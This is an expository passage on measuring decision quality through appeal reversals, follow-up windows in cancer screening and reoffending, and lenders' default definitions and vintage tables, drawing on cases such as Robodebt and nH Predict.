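naviHealth is also the source of nH Predict, an algorithm that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth over it in November 2023. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New*, describes a viral post in September 2026 about an AI with "a 90% error rate". The plaintiffs' actual allegation, as Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, reports it, is that more than 90% of denied claims were reversed when patients appealed. That is r in the formula. It would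 be the algorithm's error rate only if unappealed denials were wrong just as often and the algorithm had caused them all.

The plaintiffs and UnitedHealth disagree about what the human reviewers did. The plaintiffs say the company let the algorithm override the judgment of patients' doctors, while UnitedHealth says the tool only guides its staff and does not decide coverage. Appeal statistics can't settle this, because they don't record what the algorithm predicted or whether anyone departed from it. The company's files might settle it, and in March 2026, 28 months after the suit began, a federal judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict.

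UnitedHealth's own audit found minor problems in how the company develops its medical policies, but it did not evaluate how staff apply them, as Pifer Parduhn (2026) points out in *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials*. Information is scarce in traditional Medicare too, where the government began testing AI-assisted review in six states in January 2026. The programme's 5,944 denials became public only because of a lawsuit, according to Terzo (2026) in *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review*, and that number alone can't show how many were wrong.

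The high reversal rate in Medicare Advantage has been visible since the 2019 data. The regulator collected only totals for each insurer's contracts, which made it harder to see a pattern at one contractor or for one service. The insurers could have seen such a pattern within months, since they decided the appeals themselves. A pilot scheme to collect figures by service began in 2026.

### Reversals without errors, and errors without reversals

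Some reversed refusals may have been correct and some upheld ones wrong, although the calculations so far assume otherwise. KFF notes that an insurer may reverse a denial because the original request lacked a required document. The patient was entitled to the treatment, but the reviewer may have decided correctly based on the file at the time. If 30 of the 80 reversals in the earlier example happened for this reason, the minimum share of refusals that were wrong on the available evidence falls from 8% to 5%.

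Changes in the law can also raise the reversal rate. Australia's tribunal changed 26% of the welfare decisions it received in 2022–23 and 49% in 2023–24. The Administrative Review Council links the later figure to rulings on a method of apportioning income that proved unlawful. The agency had stopped using that method in December 2020, so many of the errors were years old. The rate also rose partly because applications fell from 7,433 to 4,741. The number of changed decisions rose by only a fifth, from 1,954 to 2,333.

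Overturn rates also depend on who hears the appeal. In 2025, large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care (insurance for people on low incomes) and 43% in the marketplaces where individuals buy their own cover. In Medicare Advantage, but not in the other two, a denial that the insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that this prompts insurers to check their denials more carefully at the first appeal. If so, the higher rate may reflect more careful appeal reviews rather than worse initial decisions.

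Settlements also make it harder to tell whether the original decision was wrong. An agency may give up a small case because defending it would cost more than the benefit, or because it fears a ruling that would apply to thousands of other cases. The statistics might record either settlement as a changed decision, even though no one has ruled that the original was wrong.

A claimant can also lose an appeal against a wrong decision, for instance by presenting the case poorly. Australians who lose at the first tribunal review can ask for a second, and in 2023–24 these second reviews changed 32% of the decisions, including some that the department had challenged. An appeal body may also apply the same mistaken rule as the original official and so repeatedly uphold wrong decisions.

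### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. The department took a person's income from annual tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights in the period and compared the result with what the person had reported. For example, a student might have earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six. Averaging would put the student's income at A$500 in every fortnight, including those in which the student correctly reported earning nothing. If the student could not explain the difference, the system raised a debt.

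Before Robodebt, officials checked the most suspicious mismatches by hand and often asked the employer for details. Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the scheme removed this check and left recipients to disprove the debt. In most cases no human took part before the department demanded the money, so the first person to examine a debt properly might be a tribunal member.

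Tribunal members soon found the flaw. Between 2016 and 2022 they questioned averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. In March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that the method was unlawful. He did so four more times that year, according to The Canberra Times. The pattern was therefore visible in 2016 and plain by early 2017, but the scheme ran until November 2019.

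The losses failed to stop it for several reasons:

- The tribunal heard first reviews in private and did not publish its decisions, so other recipients and their lawyers never learned of them.
- The department did not ask for second reviews, which would usually have led to published decisions. Its lawyers concluded that the rulings contained no error of law to challenge. On one occasion, in May 2018, an internal recommendation also warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".
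- Because some tribunal members accepted averaging, the department felt free to reject the reasoning of those who did not. It also failed to mention Carney's ruling in later cases.
- Staff did not tell the head of the department about the adverse decisions. The New Daily (2023) reports that the manager of the appeals branch had not read Carney's ruling, and told a royal commission that her 400 staff could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year.

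However, a running count of the reasons for each loss would have revealed the problem without anyone having to read all 13,000. The overall reversal rate obscured it because that rate covers welfare debts of every kind. The Guardian's *Centrelink loses more than one third of debt cases appealed to tribunal* (2017) gives 960 reversals in 2,699 appeals in the year to March 2017, or 36%. Among the decisions that dealt with averaging, 79% went against the department.

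Even that 79% understates the problem. In the class action *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the judge (Beach, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against about 433,000 people. The tribunal made roughly one decision on averaging for every 800 of them, so its reversal rate proved very little about the rest. Its reasoning was much stronger evidence. A reversal on the facts is evidence about one person, but if the method itself is unlawful, so is every debt that depends on it, including those the tribunal upheld. The royal commission found that the 114 or so decisions accepting averaging had not considered the relevant law.

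None of this means that all 433,000 people had received the right benefits. Some may have been overpaid, but averaging could not prove it.

Recipients began the class action in November 2019. A court approved a settlement of about A$112 million in 2021. In June 2026, more than nine years after Carney's first ruling, Beach approved a new settlement with A$475 million in compensation. Australia has since replaced the tribunal. The new one must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou, a judge who led the old tribunal, believes that under these rules the tribunal would have begun to act on Robodebt by March 2017. He thinks it could then have sent the next suitable case to a senior panel, but accepts that the department could have avoided a ruling from that panel by offering to settle.

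### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, the courts were slow to recognise the error. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to score childcare benefit claims for risk, and officials examined the highest-scoring claims by hand without knowing why they had scored highly. Other families came under suspicion without the algorithm, through investigations of whole childcare agencies. If parents could not document every payment, the authority often demanded the full year's benefit back. A missing receipt or a small unpaid contribution could leave them owing tens of thousands of euros.

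Parents appealed, but for years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this all-or-nothing approach. It abandoned the approach only in October 2019 and later acknowledged that it had taken too long to do so. An evaluator who counted the court's reversals in 2018 would have concluded that the authority was mostly right, but the low count reflected a harsh reading of the law that the court and the authority shared.

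Complaints gave an earlier warning than judgments. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman published a report criticising the treatment of 232 families and calling for their compensation. The authority had stopped their benefits in 2014. A lawyer inside the authority had already recommended compensation in March 2017. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

### Posts and accounts in the European Union

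The EU's Digital Services Act lets users challenge a platform's decision through the platform's own complaints system, an independent dispute body or a court. People who report a post can also challenge a decision to leave it up, so these appeals reveal decisions that were too lenient as well as ones that were too harsh. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) counts 165 million internal appeals, 30% of which platforms decided in the user's favor.

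The independent bodies reverse platforms' decisions more often. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026, taking 65 days on average (*Transparency Report*, 2026). Where it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. But in 72% of its decisions, the platform had not supplied the content, and the Centre found for the user by default.

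| What the user challenged | Decisions | Reviewed with the content | Platform overturned after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of a post | nearly 1,800 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| Leaving a post up | over 3,200 | over 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspension of an account | about 5,000 | under 150 | 35% |

A default penalizes a platform for not cooperating and doesn't establish that its decision was wrong. The overall reversal rate is 88% if defaults count as errors and 17% if they all count as correct decisions. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society reported an earlier figure from the same body, which had overturned over three-quarters of decisions, but that total also mixed defaults with real disagreements. The evidence is weakest for suspensions, where the share of wrong decisions could be anywhere from about 1% to 98%, even among users who complained.

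The 63% for posts left up partly reflects who complained. Three campaign groups that look for posts they believe break the rules brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases. Their success is therefore poor evidence of how often platforms get such decisions wrong overall. It is still good evidence that platforms miss hate speech, particularly in smaller languages. The Centre overturned 84% of the decisions challenged by one of the groups, which mostly reported posts in Slovak.

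Another body, User Rights in Berlin, found against platforms in 84.4% of concluded cases, but in 72.1% of those it reviewed in substance. In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work for User Rights, treat these reversals as feedback that platforms could use to adjust their automated systems. A platform would need to know whether software or a moderator made each reversed decision, and the published rates combine the two. Platforms have had their own appeal results since the law took effect, so they could have looked for patterns in reversals well before the dispute bodies began publishing results.

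The dispute bodies' decisions are not binding, and platforms differ in how often they follow them. Eder and colleagues report that the final result matched User Rights' recommendation in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok and about 13% at Meta.

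## How long to follow people after screening or release

An evaluator who looks for cancers or arrests in a registry has to decide when to stop counting. If the follow-up window is too short, the evaluator will miss some mistakes, but if it is too long, the count will include events that nobody could have foreseen, such as a tumour that began to grow a year after the mammogram.

### How a short window can reverse a ranking

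Let F(W) be the share of eventual bad events that have happened by time W. If a share p of a reviewer's lenient decisions eventually end badly, an evaluator who stops at W sees only

observed rate = p × F(W)

This can change the ranking of reviewers only if F(W) differs among them. Suppose two judges each release 1,000 defendants. Police eventually rearrest 300 of judge A's defendants and 240 of judge B's, but tend to rearrest judge B's sooner.

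| Window | Share of A's rearrests seen | A's rearrests so far | Share of B's rearrests seen | B's rearrests so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 120 | 60% | 144 |
| 2 years | 70% | 210 | 80% | 192 |
| 3 years | 85% | 255 | 90% | 216 |
| No limit | 100% | 300 | 100% | 240 |

Judge A looks better after one year of follow-up, but judge B looks better after two. The early ranking is wrong whenever the ratio of the shares seen, F_B(W) / F_A(W), is greater than p_A / p_B, which is 1.25 here. The ratio of the shares is 1.5 after one year, so the ranking is reversed, but it falls to 1.14 after two years, so the ranking is correct.

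Real groups can differ by more than this. The Ministry of Justice's *Exploratory Analysis of Proven Reoffending Rates by Follow-Up Period* covers people in England and Wales who left prison, or received a caution or a non-custodial sentence, in the year to March 2017. Of adults with prison sentences of six months or less, 66.9% reoffended within a year and 85.5% within seven years, so 78% of those who reoffended within seven years did so in the first. For sentences of more than ten years, the rates were 8.9% and 33.5%, and the share was only 27%. Adults whose original offence was robbery had a one-year rate of 30.7%, close to the average for all adults, but their seven-year rate of 72.6% was the highest for any offence.

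Among children, those with community penalties reoffended most until the fourth year, when those released from custody overtook them. The groups were small. The ministry found that the order of groups generally stayed the same.

### One, two or three years after a mammogram

US studies of breast screening often follow women for one year because many American women have a mammogram annually. The Johns Hopkins study did this for many of its participants. In Sweden, Gommers and colleagues counted cancers until the next screening round, or for two years after a woman's last scheduled screen. British women wait three years between screens, and clinics often run late. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, therefore allowed 39 months, and Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues allowed 40. A strict 36-month limit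 would have missed any cancer that caused symptoms in month 37 while the woman was waiting for a late appointment.

The Cambridge data collected by Kilburn-Toppin and colleagues show how the length of follow-up affects measured sensitivity. Readers found 463 cancers at screening. The table adds the interval cancers year by year and shows what the readers' sensitivity would have been if the study had stopped after each year.

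| Window | Interval cancers so far | Sensitivity | Invasive interval cancers visible in hindsight so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 53 | 90% | 10 |
| 2 years | 131 | 78% | 18 |
| Full interval, up to 40 months | 260 | 64% | 28 |

The same mammogram readings give a sensitivity of 90% or 64%, depending on how long after screening cancers are counted. A US figure based on one year of follow-up will therefore look better than a British figure based on longer follow-up, even if the readers are equally good.

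The last column shows the drawback of waiting. After the first year, another 187 invasive interval cancers appeared, but a review panel found only 18 of them visible on the original mammogram. The later cancers also tended to be less advanced. At least 43% of those found in the second and third years were early-stage, compared with 23% in the first, although the stage was often unknown. So a one-year count leaves out most interval cancers, but readers could have caught a larger share of the ones it includes.

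However, a one-year count underrepresents cancers in women with dense breasts, whose tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram. Their interval cancers took longer to appear, and one year of follow-up revealed 16% of them, compared with 31% in other women. A reader who examined mostly mammograms of dense breasts would look too good after one year, for the same reason that judge A did.

### Cancers found at the next screen

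Studies also differ in how they treat a cancer that causes no symptoms and turns up at the next routine screen. MASAI did not count such cancers as misses, but Kelly and colleagues did. They ran Google's software on old mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services. Readers had found 876 cancers at the original screen, another 336 appeared as interval cancers, and 789 came to light at the next screen. The published figures imply three different sensitivities for the same software:

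| Cancers that count | Number | Flagged by the AI | AI sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found at the original screen | 876 | about 800 | 91% |
| Those plus interval cancers | 1,212 | about 884 | 73% |
| Those plus cancers found at the next screen | 2,001 | about 1,082 | 54% |

On the widest definition, the first human reader's sensitivity was 43.7%, compared with 73.8% for standard reading in MASAI. Most of the apparent gap arises because the widest definition counts cancers found at the next screen, which MASAI left out. Without those cancers, the British services found 876 of 1,212, or 72%. Some of the rest of the gap comes from comparing one reader with a whole screening service.

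There is a good argument for the wider definition. If only cancers found at the original screen count, the readers' joint decision is right about all of them by construction, and the AI can at best equal it. Including later cancers makes it possible to count any that the AI detected and the readers missed.

Many of the 789 tumours may have been invisible, or not yet there, three years earlier, so neither 43.7% nor 54.1% measures how many visible cancers were missed. The AI flagged 25% of the mammograms that preceded these next-screen cancers but marked the exact site in only about half of those cases, so it may have located around 13% of the cancers. Comparing the two percentages is still useful because the reader and the AI were scored against the same list, though the AI also recalled more women (6.5% against 5.5%) and was credited for some marks in the wrong place.

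Combining screen-detected and interval cancers in one score can also hide a weakness. *Breast cancer risk assessment for screening* (Tendero, Larroza and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that predicts which Spanish women with a clear mammogram will have cancer within two years. Of the 418 women who did, 320 had cancers found by screening and 98 had interval cancers. The study measured the probability that the model ranks a woman with cancer above one without, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.75 overall, but 0.79 for screen-detected cancers and only 0.59 for interval cancers. An evaluator with only the overall score would not know that the model did little better than guessing on interval cancers, which screening programmes most want to prevent.

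A very short follow-up period is enough for some purposes. Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI silently alongside routine screening at 12 sites and followed 9,266 cases for three months. That was long enough to learn whether recalled women had cancer, but not whether cleared women did. Within about two weeks, the researchers saw that the AI would have recalled 11–12% of women, compared with 4–5% for the first reader, and they made it less sensitive.

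### One, two or three years after release

The Ministry of Justice's figures suggest what follow-up periods of different lengths would miss in criminal justice. The last column is calculated as if the seven-year total were complete, although that total was still rising by 1.6 percentage points a year.

| Window | Reoffended | Share of the seven-year total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14.0% | 26% |
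| 1 year | 29.4% | 55% |
| 2 years | 38.6% | 72% |
| 3 years | 43.7% | 82% |
| 5 years | 49.6% | 93% |
| 7 years | 53.2% | 100% |

The ministry uses a one-year follow-up for its official statistics and defends that choice partly by noting that people who reoffended in the first year committed 80% of all reoffences recorded over seven years. That is a good reason to use one year for identifying persistent offenders, but a weaker one for judging individual release decisions, because 45% of the people who reoffended did so only after the first year.

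American studies usually wait longer. Federal law requires prison staff to assess each prisoner's risk of reoffending, and *Federal Prisons* (2026), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, reports that about 45% of people released from federal prisons are rearrested or return to prison within three years. *Recidivism of Prisoners Released in 30 States in 2005* (Durose, Cooper and Snyder, 2014) extended the Bureau of Justice Statistics' usual follow-up from three years to five. Police had arrested 67.8% of the former state prisoners after three years and 76.6% after five. The bureau later followed people released in 2008 for ten years and found that about 82% had been arrested. Three years is therefore long enough for many purposes, but a study that stops there will miss the noticeable minority who are first rearrested later.

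The English figures include people who received only a caution, and they count convictions and cautions rather than arrests, so the comparison does not show that former prisoners behave worse in the United States than in England.

### Arrest, charge or conviction

Arrests appear in the records first, but some of the people arrested are innocent, and arrests depend on where police look. A conviction is stronger evidence of a crime, but it takes longer and leaves out offences that nobody could prove. A charge comes between the two and depends on the prosecutor. A person can also return to prison for breaking the conditions of release without committing a new crime. In 23 of the states that Durose and colleagues studied, 49.7% of former prisoners had an arrest or violation within three years that sent them back to prison, well below the 67.8% arrested across all 30 states. The Bureau of Justice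 Statistics' *View the redesigned and updated RPE tool* describes a database that reports new arrests, new convictions and returns to prison separately, so users can check whether a finding depends on the measure.

All these measures miss crimes that never reach the authorities. The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to proven reoffending statistics* (2026) notes that police in England and Wales recorded 5.2 million offences in 2025, while a survey of victims estimated 9.6 million crimes.

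Counting convictions requires a second wait. The ministry counts offences committed within 12 months, then allows another six months for a court to convict the person or for police to issue a caution. Suppose someone leaves prison on 30 September 2024 and steals a car 11 months later. The theft counts if a court convicts them in month 17, but not in month 19. If they steal the car in the first month instead, the courts have 17 months to reach a verdict, so early offences are more likely to count than late ones.

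The results for July to September 2024 came out on 30 July 2026, 22 months after the quarter ended. The Ministry of Justice's *Proven Reoffending Statistics Quarterly Bulletin, July to September 2024* (2026) reports an overall reoffending rate of 29.9%, up 1.9 percentage points in a year. This rate covers people with cautions and non-custodial sentences as well as those who left custody. The bulletin warns that court backlogs push some convictions past the deadline for being counted, and that the rate can rise when courts catch up. Some of the increase may therefore reflect faster courts rather than more crime. Court delays also affect comparisons between follow-up periods. An offence in month 11 with a conviction in month 19 is missing from the one-year rate but appears in the two-year rate, so some of the rise from 29.4% to 38.6% comes from first-year offences whose convictions came too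 late for the one-year rate.

### Stopping when the case closes

A bail decision applies only until case disposition, when the court resolves the case. After that, the person may be in prison, on probation or free of any supervision. Researchers who want to know whether defendants behaved while awaiting trial therefore have good reason to stop following them at disposition.

But cases last for different lengths of time. Suppose that each month police arrest 3% of the released defendants who have not been arrested yet. After two months they will have arrested 5.9%, and after six months 16.7%. A judge whose cases take six months would seem to make far worse decisions than one whose cases take two, even if their defendants were equally risky. (Days in jail cause a further problem, because a person in custody can't commit a crime outside.)

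Koppel and Ropac (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Eliminating Bail on Recidivism*, limited this problem by ending follow-up at six months or disposition, whichever came first. They studied a change in the law, not an algorithm. In January 2020, New York stopped judges from setting bail for most misdemeanours and nonviolent felonies. They compared people facing those charges with people whose charges still allowed bail, before and after the change, in the suburbs of New York City and upstate.

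For defendants who already had another case pending, the reform raised the share rearrested before disposition by 6.6 percentage points. Over two years, it lowered the share rearrested by an estimated 1.1 points, which was not statistically significant. Detention may have postponed some arrests without preventing them. Before the reform, police rearrested 26% of this group in the pretrial window but 61% within two years, so many people arrested early would probably have been arrested eventually. Detention may also make later crime more likely. A yes-or-no measure of rearrest could hide repeated arrests of the same people, but Koppel and Ropac found a broadly similar pattern when they counted new prosecutions.

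Part of the difference may come from the data, though, because the pretrial measure includes every rearrest, while the two-year measure includes only those that led to a prosecution. The increase also may not disappear with time. The Data Collaborative for Justice's *Testing the Long-Term Impact of Bail Reform Across New York State* followed people for 50 months after the state had amended the law, and still found more rearrests among people with a recent criminal record. It used a different method and a broader definition of high risk, so the two results don't directly conflict.

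A judge who has to protect the public until trial needs the pretrial figure, while a legislature that wants to know whether detention reduces crime needs the figure from the longer follow-up.

### Choosing the window in advance

Evaluators should fix the window before they see any outcomes. Otherwise, someone who preferred judge A could stop after one year, and someone who preferred judge B could hold out for two. The studies above suggest some further rules:

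1. Match the main window to the period the decision was meant to cover, such as the time until the next screen or the end of the case. Lenders face a similar choice with loans of different lengths.
2. Follow everyone for the same length of time where possible. Where cases end at different times, compare people after the same number of days at risk.
3. Set a separate allowance for late appointments or slow courts, and check whether the delays have changed.
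4. Use the same event in every window. If a short window counts arrests and a long one counts prosecutions, nobody can tell how much of the difference is due to time.
5. Report shorter and longer windows too, including those that give a less welcome answer.

Researchers can use older cases to find out how short the window can safely be. If a court has seven years of records, they can calculate F(W) for each judge or type of defendant. If the shares are similar after one year, a one-year comparison should rank the judges correctly, unless their caseloads have changed since. If the shares differ as much as they do between short and long prison sentences, researchers need to wait longer or compare only similar defendants.

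Deciding when to stop follow-up requires evidence about whether later events were related to the decision. In screening, a panel can provide this by reviewing the original mammograms. Most of the third-year cancers in Cambridge were not visible on the original mammogram, but 10 of the 28 cancers that were visible appeared in that year, so stopping after two years would have hidden more than a third of the possible misses. Bail decisions can't be checked this way, because a panel can't see a future arrest in a three-year-old file. A randomised trial can partly substitute for a panel, because unrelated arrests should be about equally common in both groups. Once the gap between the groups has stopped changing for a year or two, further follow-up will probably add more unrelated arrests than information about the decision.

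## How lenders define default and follow loans over time

Lenders follow up their decisions more routinely than courts or screening programmes do. Borrowers owe a payment every month, so a lender can record new evidence about each loan monthly without searching anyone else's registry. Lenders count defaults over two or three years and check for late payments in the meantime to judge their decisions sooner. They still have to decide how late a payment must be to count as a default and how long to follow each loan.

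### From a late payment to a default

Days past due is the number of days since the due date of a payment that the borrower still hasn't made in full. Partial payments complicate the count. The Federal Reserve's *Uniform Retail-Credit Classification and Account-Management Policy*, which US regulators issued in 2000, allows two methods. A bank may treat a payment of at least 90% of the instalment as a full one, or it may add up the shortfalls. If a borrower owes $300 a month and pays $276, the borrower is never late under the first method, but under the second the shortfalls add up to more than a full instalment after 13 months.

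The main European rule is Article 178 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, *Default of an obligor*. A borrower is in default when more than 90 days past due on a material debt, or earlier if the bank thinks the borrower is unlikely to pay in full without steps such as seizing collateral. For example, a loan counts as in default if the bank eases the terms for a borrower in financial difficulty and this reduces the present value of the remaining payments by more than 1%. The European Banking Authority (EBA (2026)) kept this threshold when it amended its guidelines in May.

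The second test depends on the bank's own opinion, so lenders help produce the evidence about their decisions. The child protection agency in Colorado did the same when it decided which children to remove.

Charge-off is a separate step in which the lender records the debt as a loss. The US policy requires it at 120 days past due for loans with a fixed schedule and at 180 days for credit cards and other revolving credit. Before that policy, lenders charged off revolving accounts from 120 to 240 days past due, according to the Federal Register (1999). Comparing lenders by their first-year charge-offs would have favoured those that charged off later, even if borrowers at every lender behaved identically.

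A lender can also re-age a late credit card account, which means making it current again without collecting everything overdue. US banks may normally do this at most once a year and twice in five years, after the borrower has made three monthly minimum payments in a row or paid the equivalent. An account could be 100 days late in month 10, be re-aged in month 14 and look healthy in month 24. An evaluator can catch this default by counting every loan that was ever 90 days late, not just those late when the window closes. Researchers who tried both definitions on seven years of Irish data found that default at any time was also easier to predict.

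To build a scoring model, lenders sort old loans into "good" and "bad". The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a manual for US bank examiners, explains that for borrowers with sound credit, "good" usually means little or no lateness, and "bad" usually means at least 90 days late, a charge-off or a public record of financial trouble. Some lenders use 60 days instead of 90.

Some borrowers fall between good and bad, such as those who were 45 days late once and then caught up. Lenders may label these loans "indeterminate"; Pega's *Outcome definition settings*, a software manual, gives "insignificant arrears" as an example. Leaving them out gives a model a clearer contrast to learn from, but it can hide differences between loan officers. Suppose two officers each approve 1,000 loans, of which 40 turn bad. The first officer's other borrowers all pay on time, while 60 of the second's are indeterminate.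 Without the indeterminate loans, the bad rates are 4.0% and 4.3%, so the officers look almost the same.

### Using roll rates to choose the cut-off

A roll rate is the share of the money at one stage of lateness that moves to the next stage a month later. The OCC's *Credit Card Lending* (2021), a handbook from the regulator of US national banks, works through an example with a portfolio of about $1 billion. In the latest quarter, an average of 3.42% of the money owed on up-to-date accounts became 30 days late the next month. Of the money already 30 days late, 42.58% reached 60 days. The next two rates were 67.12% and 72.12%, which took it to 120 days, where the example counts it as lost. Multiplying all four gives the expected loss on accounts that are now up to date:

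3.42% × 42.58% × 67.12% × 72.12% = 0.70%

The OCC uses roll rates to forecast losses, but they can also help a lender decide how late a loan must be to count as "bad". The table shows what happens to $100 that has just become 30 days late.

| Cut-off for "bad" | Amount that reaches the cut-off | Share of that amount that goes on to 120 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $100 | 21% |
| 60 days | $43 | 48% |
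| 90 days | $29 | 72% |

A cut-off of 30 days past due gives the lender its evidence two months sooner than a cut-off of 90, but almost four-fifths of the money it labels bad never reaches 120 days. At 60 days, the label is wrong about half the time. Ninety days is the first cut-off at which most of the money labelled bad is later lost, which is a reason to use it for judging approvals. A lender might still track loans that reach 60 days as an early warning.

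A stricter definition also leaves fewer bad loans to learn from. The FDIC's manual suggests using at least 1,000 bad accounts to build a model, so if 4% of loans turn bad, a lender needs 25,000 loans. Bennett (2005), in *Under-exposed*, tested a looser definition, two missed payments instead of three, because some lenders' portfolios contained too few bad loans. At the OCC's roll rates, moving the cutoff from 90 days past due to 60 would label about 50% more money as bad, but a smaller share of the total labeled bad would end in loss.

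The OCC's simplified example assumes that all the money owed at one stage came from the stage before, but some borrowers stay equally late for months and others go bankrupt without passing through every stage. To find out how many borrowers recover, a lender has to follow individual accounts. Roll rates are also a poor guide to new approvals. Most balances are up to date at any moment, so the rates react slowly when a lender relaxes its standards. The OCC also warns that their predictive power declines after nine months.

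### Why twelve months can be too short

Lenders call the follow-up period the performance window. The Basel rules on bank capital require estimates of the probability of a 90-day default within 12 months, as FICO's *Can Focusing on Basel II Increase Your Bank's Bad Debt?* explains. A 12-month window suits capital calculations, which a bank can redo as its loans age. But a bank approves a loan only once, and the loan may run for years. Because a borrower must be more than 90 days late to count as in default, only those who stop paying within about nine months can default by month 12.

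In an example from FICO, a bank's unsecured loans had a bad rate of 2.5% after 12 months, 4.5% after 18 and 5.5% after 24. More than half of the loans that went bad within two years did so in the second year. The bank's model was trained on 12-month outcomes, so it classed those borrowers as good and would have favoured applicants like them. FICO sells scoring models and chose the example, so it may not be typical. But regulators describe longer windows as normal. The OCC says many scoring models use 24 to 36 months, and the FDIC says the credit scores US lenders commonly buy rank people by their risk of falling seriously behind on payments over 24 months.

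In the Irish study, logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, predicted default significantly less well when the window was longer than six months. This means only that the near future is easier to predict, so it isn't a reason to prefer short windows. A lender that chose whichever window made its model look most accurate would choose a short one and never count the later defaults. The study also dealt with existing customers, whose past payments the model could use, and the model did best with 12 months of them. A new applicant may have no payment history with the lender.

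Long windows also have drawbacks. Bennett notes that lenders may wait more than two years for bad loans to emerge, and by then the earlier borrowers may no longer resemble current applicants. The OCC warns that waiting up to three years for a valid test may be unsafe. It describes checks at 3, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 18 months, in which a bank compares its new loans with how the loans used to build the model were performing at the same age. These checks use early lateness as a substitute outcome.

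Lee and Lee (2025), in *A Behavioral Scorecard Model Using Survival Analysis*, avoid committing to one window. They used about 1.9 million 30-year mortgages in data from Freddie Mac, a US company that buys home loans from lenders. They counted a loan as bad once it was 60 days late and stopped following it after 36 months. Their model estimates the hazard, which is the probability that a loan goes bad in a given month if it hasn't done so already. If h₁ is the hazard in month 1, h₂ in month 2 and so on, then (ignoring loans that borrowers repay early)

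probability of default by month t = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₜ)

With a steady default hazard of 0.2% a month, the probability that a loan has defaulted is 2.4% after 12 months, 4.7% after 24 and 7.0% after 36. A lender can therefore calculate the probability for any of these windows without building a new model.

Lee and Lee used a six-month window to test how well the model ranked loans. On the measure used for the Spanish cancer model, where guessing scores 0.5, the model scored 0.82 on the loans it had learned from and 0.70 on loans granted just afterwards, in July 2021. It also predicted too few defaults in 2022 and 2023, possibly because the economy had changed. The method still requires waiting, because a model can learn the hazard in month 30 only from loans that have lasted 30 months.

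### Reading a vintage table

A vintage is all the loans granted in the same month or quarter. Lenders follow each vintage separately and record what share of its loans has defaulted by each age. The OCC calls vintage tables and charts "fundamental and indispensable". The made-up example below shows vintages as of the end of June 2026, and loans repaid early still count in the total.

| Loans granted in | Defaulted by 6 months | By 12 months | By 18 months | By 24 months |
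|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2024 | 0.5% | 2.0% | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| October–December 2024 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 4.3% | |
| April–June 2025 | 0.8% | 3.0% | | |

The empty cells are ages that the loans haven't reached. At 12 months, the oldest age that all three vintages have reached, the default rates are 2.0%, 2.4% and 3.0%, from the oldest vintage to the newest. The newest loans are therefore defaulting 1.5 times as often as the oldest ones did at that age. The latest figures for each vintage, 4.6%, 4.3% and 3.0%, wrongly suggest that lending is improving, because they compare loans that are 24, 18 and 12 months old.

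A single default rate for the whole portfolio can mislead in the same way, especially if the lender is growing. Suppose a lender's portfolio has grown from $60 million to $100 million in a year, and $3 million of its loans are seriously late. That is 3% of the current total, but many of the current loans are too new to be seriously late. The OCC describes a "lagged" measure that divides by the earlier total instead, which gives 5%. This correction is rough, and a vintage table is better because it compares loans of the same age.

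Lenders often fill the empty cells with forecasts. In the oldest vintage, the default rate at 24 months was 2.3 times the rate at 12 months. If the newest vintage follows the same pattern, 6.9% of its loans will have defaulted by 24 months. According to the OCC, vintage forecasts of charge-offs more than a year ahead are usually more accurate than roll-rate forecasts, but they assume that new loans will behave like old ones. If the lender had just attracted more borrowers who default early, the 24-month rate might be well below 6.9%.

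### Loan age, lending policy and the economy

The figures in a vintage table can vary for three reasons. Loans tend to default more at some ages than at others, which gives all the curves a similar shape. A change in lending policy affects only the loans granted after it. A recession affects every vintage in the same calendar months, whatever the age of the loans.

The Freddie Mac data contain a dramatic example of the last. These are the mortgages that Lee and Lee followed for up to 36 months:

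| Year granted | Loans | Became 60 days late | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 357,132 | 18,271 | 5.1% |
| 2019 | 403,324 | 22,961 | 5.7% |
| 2020 | 501,132 | 13,673 | 2.7% |
| 2021 | 613,717 | 15,987 | 2.6% |

The share halved between 2019 and 2020. The monthly figures suggest that the timing of the pandemic explains this fall, rather than lenders becoming much better at choosing borrowers. In March 2020, 326 loans went bad. In May, as the pandemic disrupted the economy, 14,171 did, and in June another 9,341. Those two months account for a third of all the bad loans in the table, although some of the borrowers may have been on payment holidays. At least 90% of the bad loans from 2018 and 2019 went bad in April 2020 or later. Many of the 2020 loans and all of the 2021 loans had not yet been made in May 2020, so they missed the worst of the shock.

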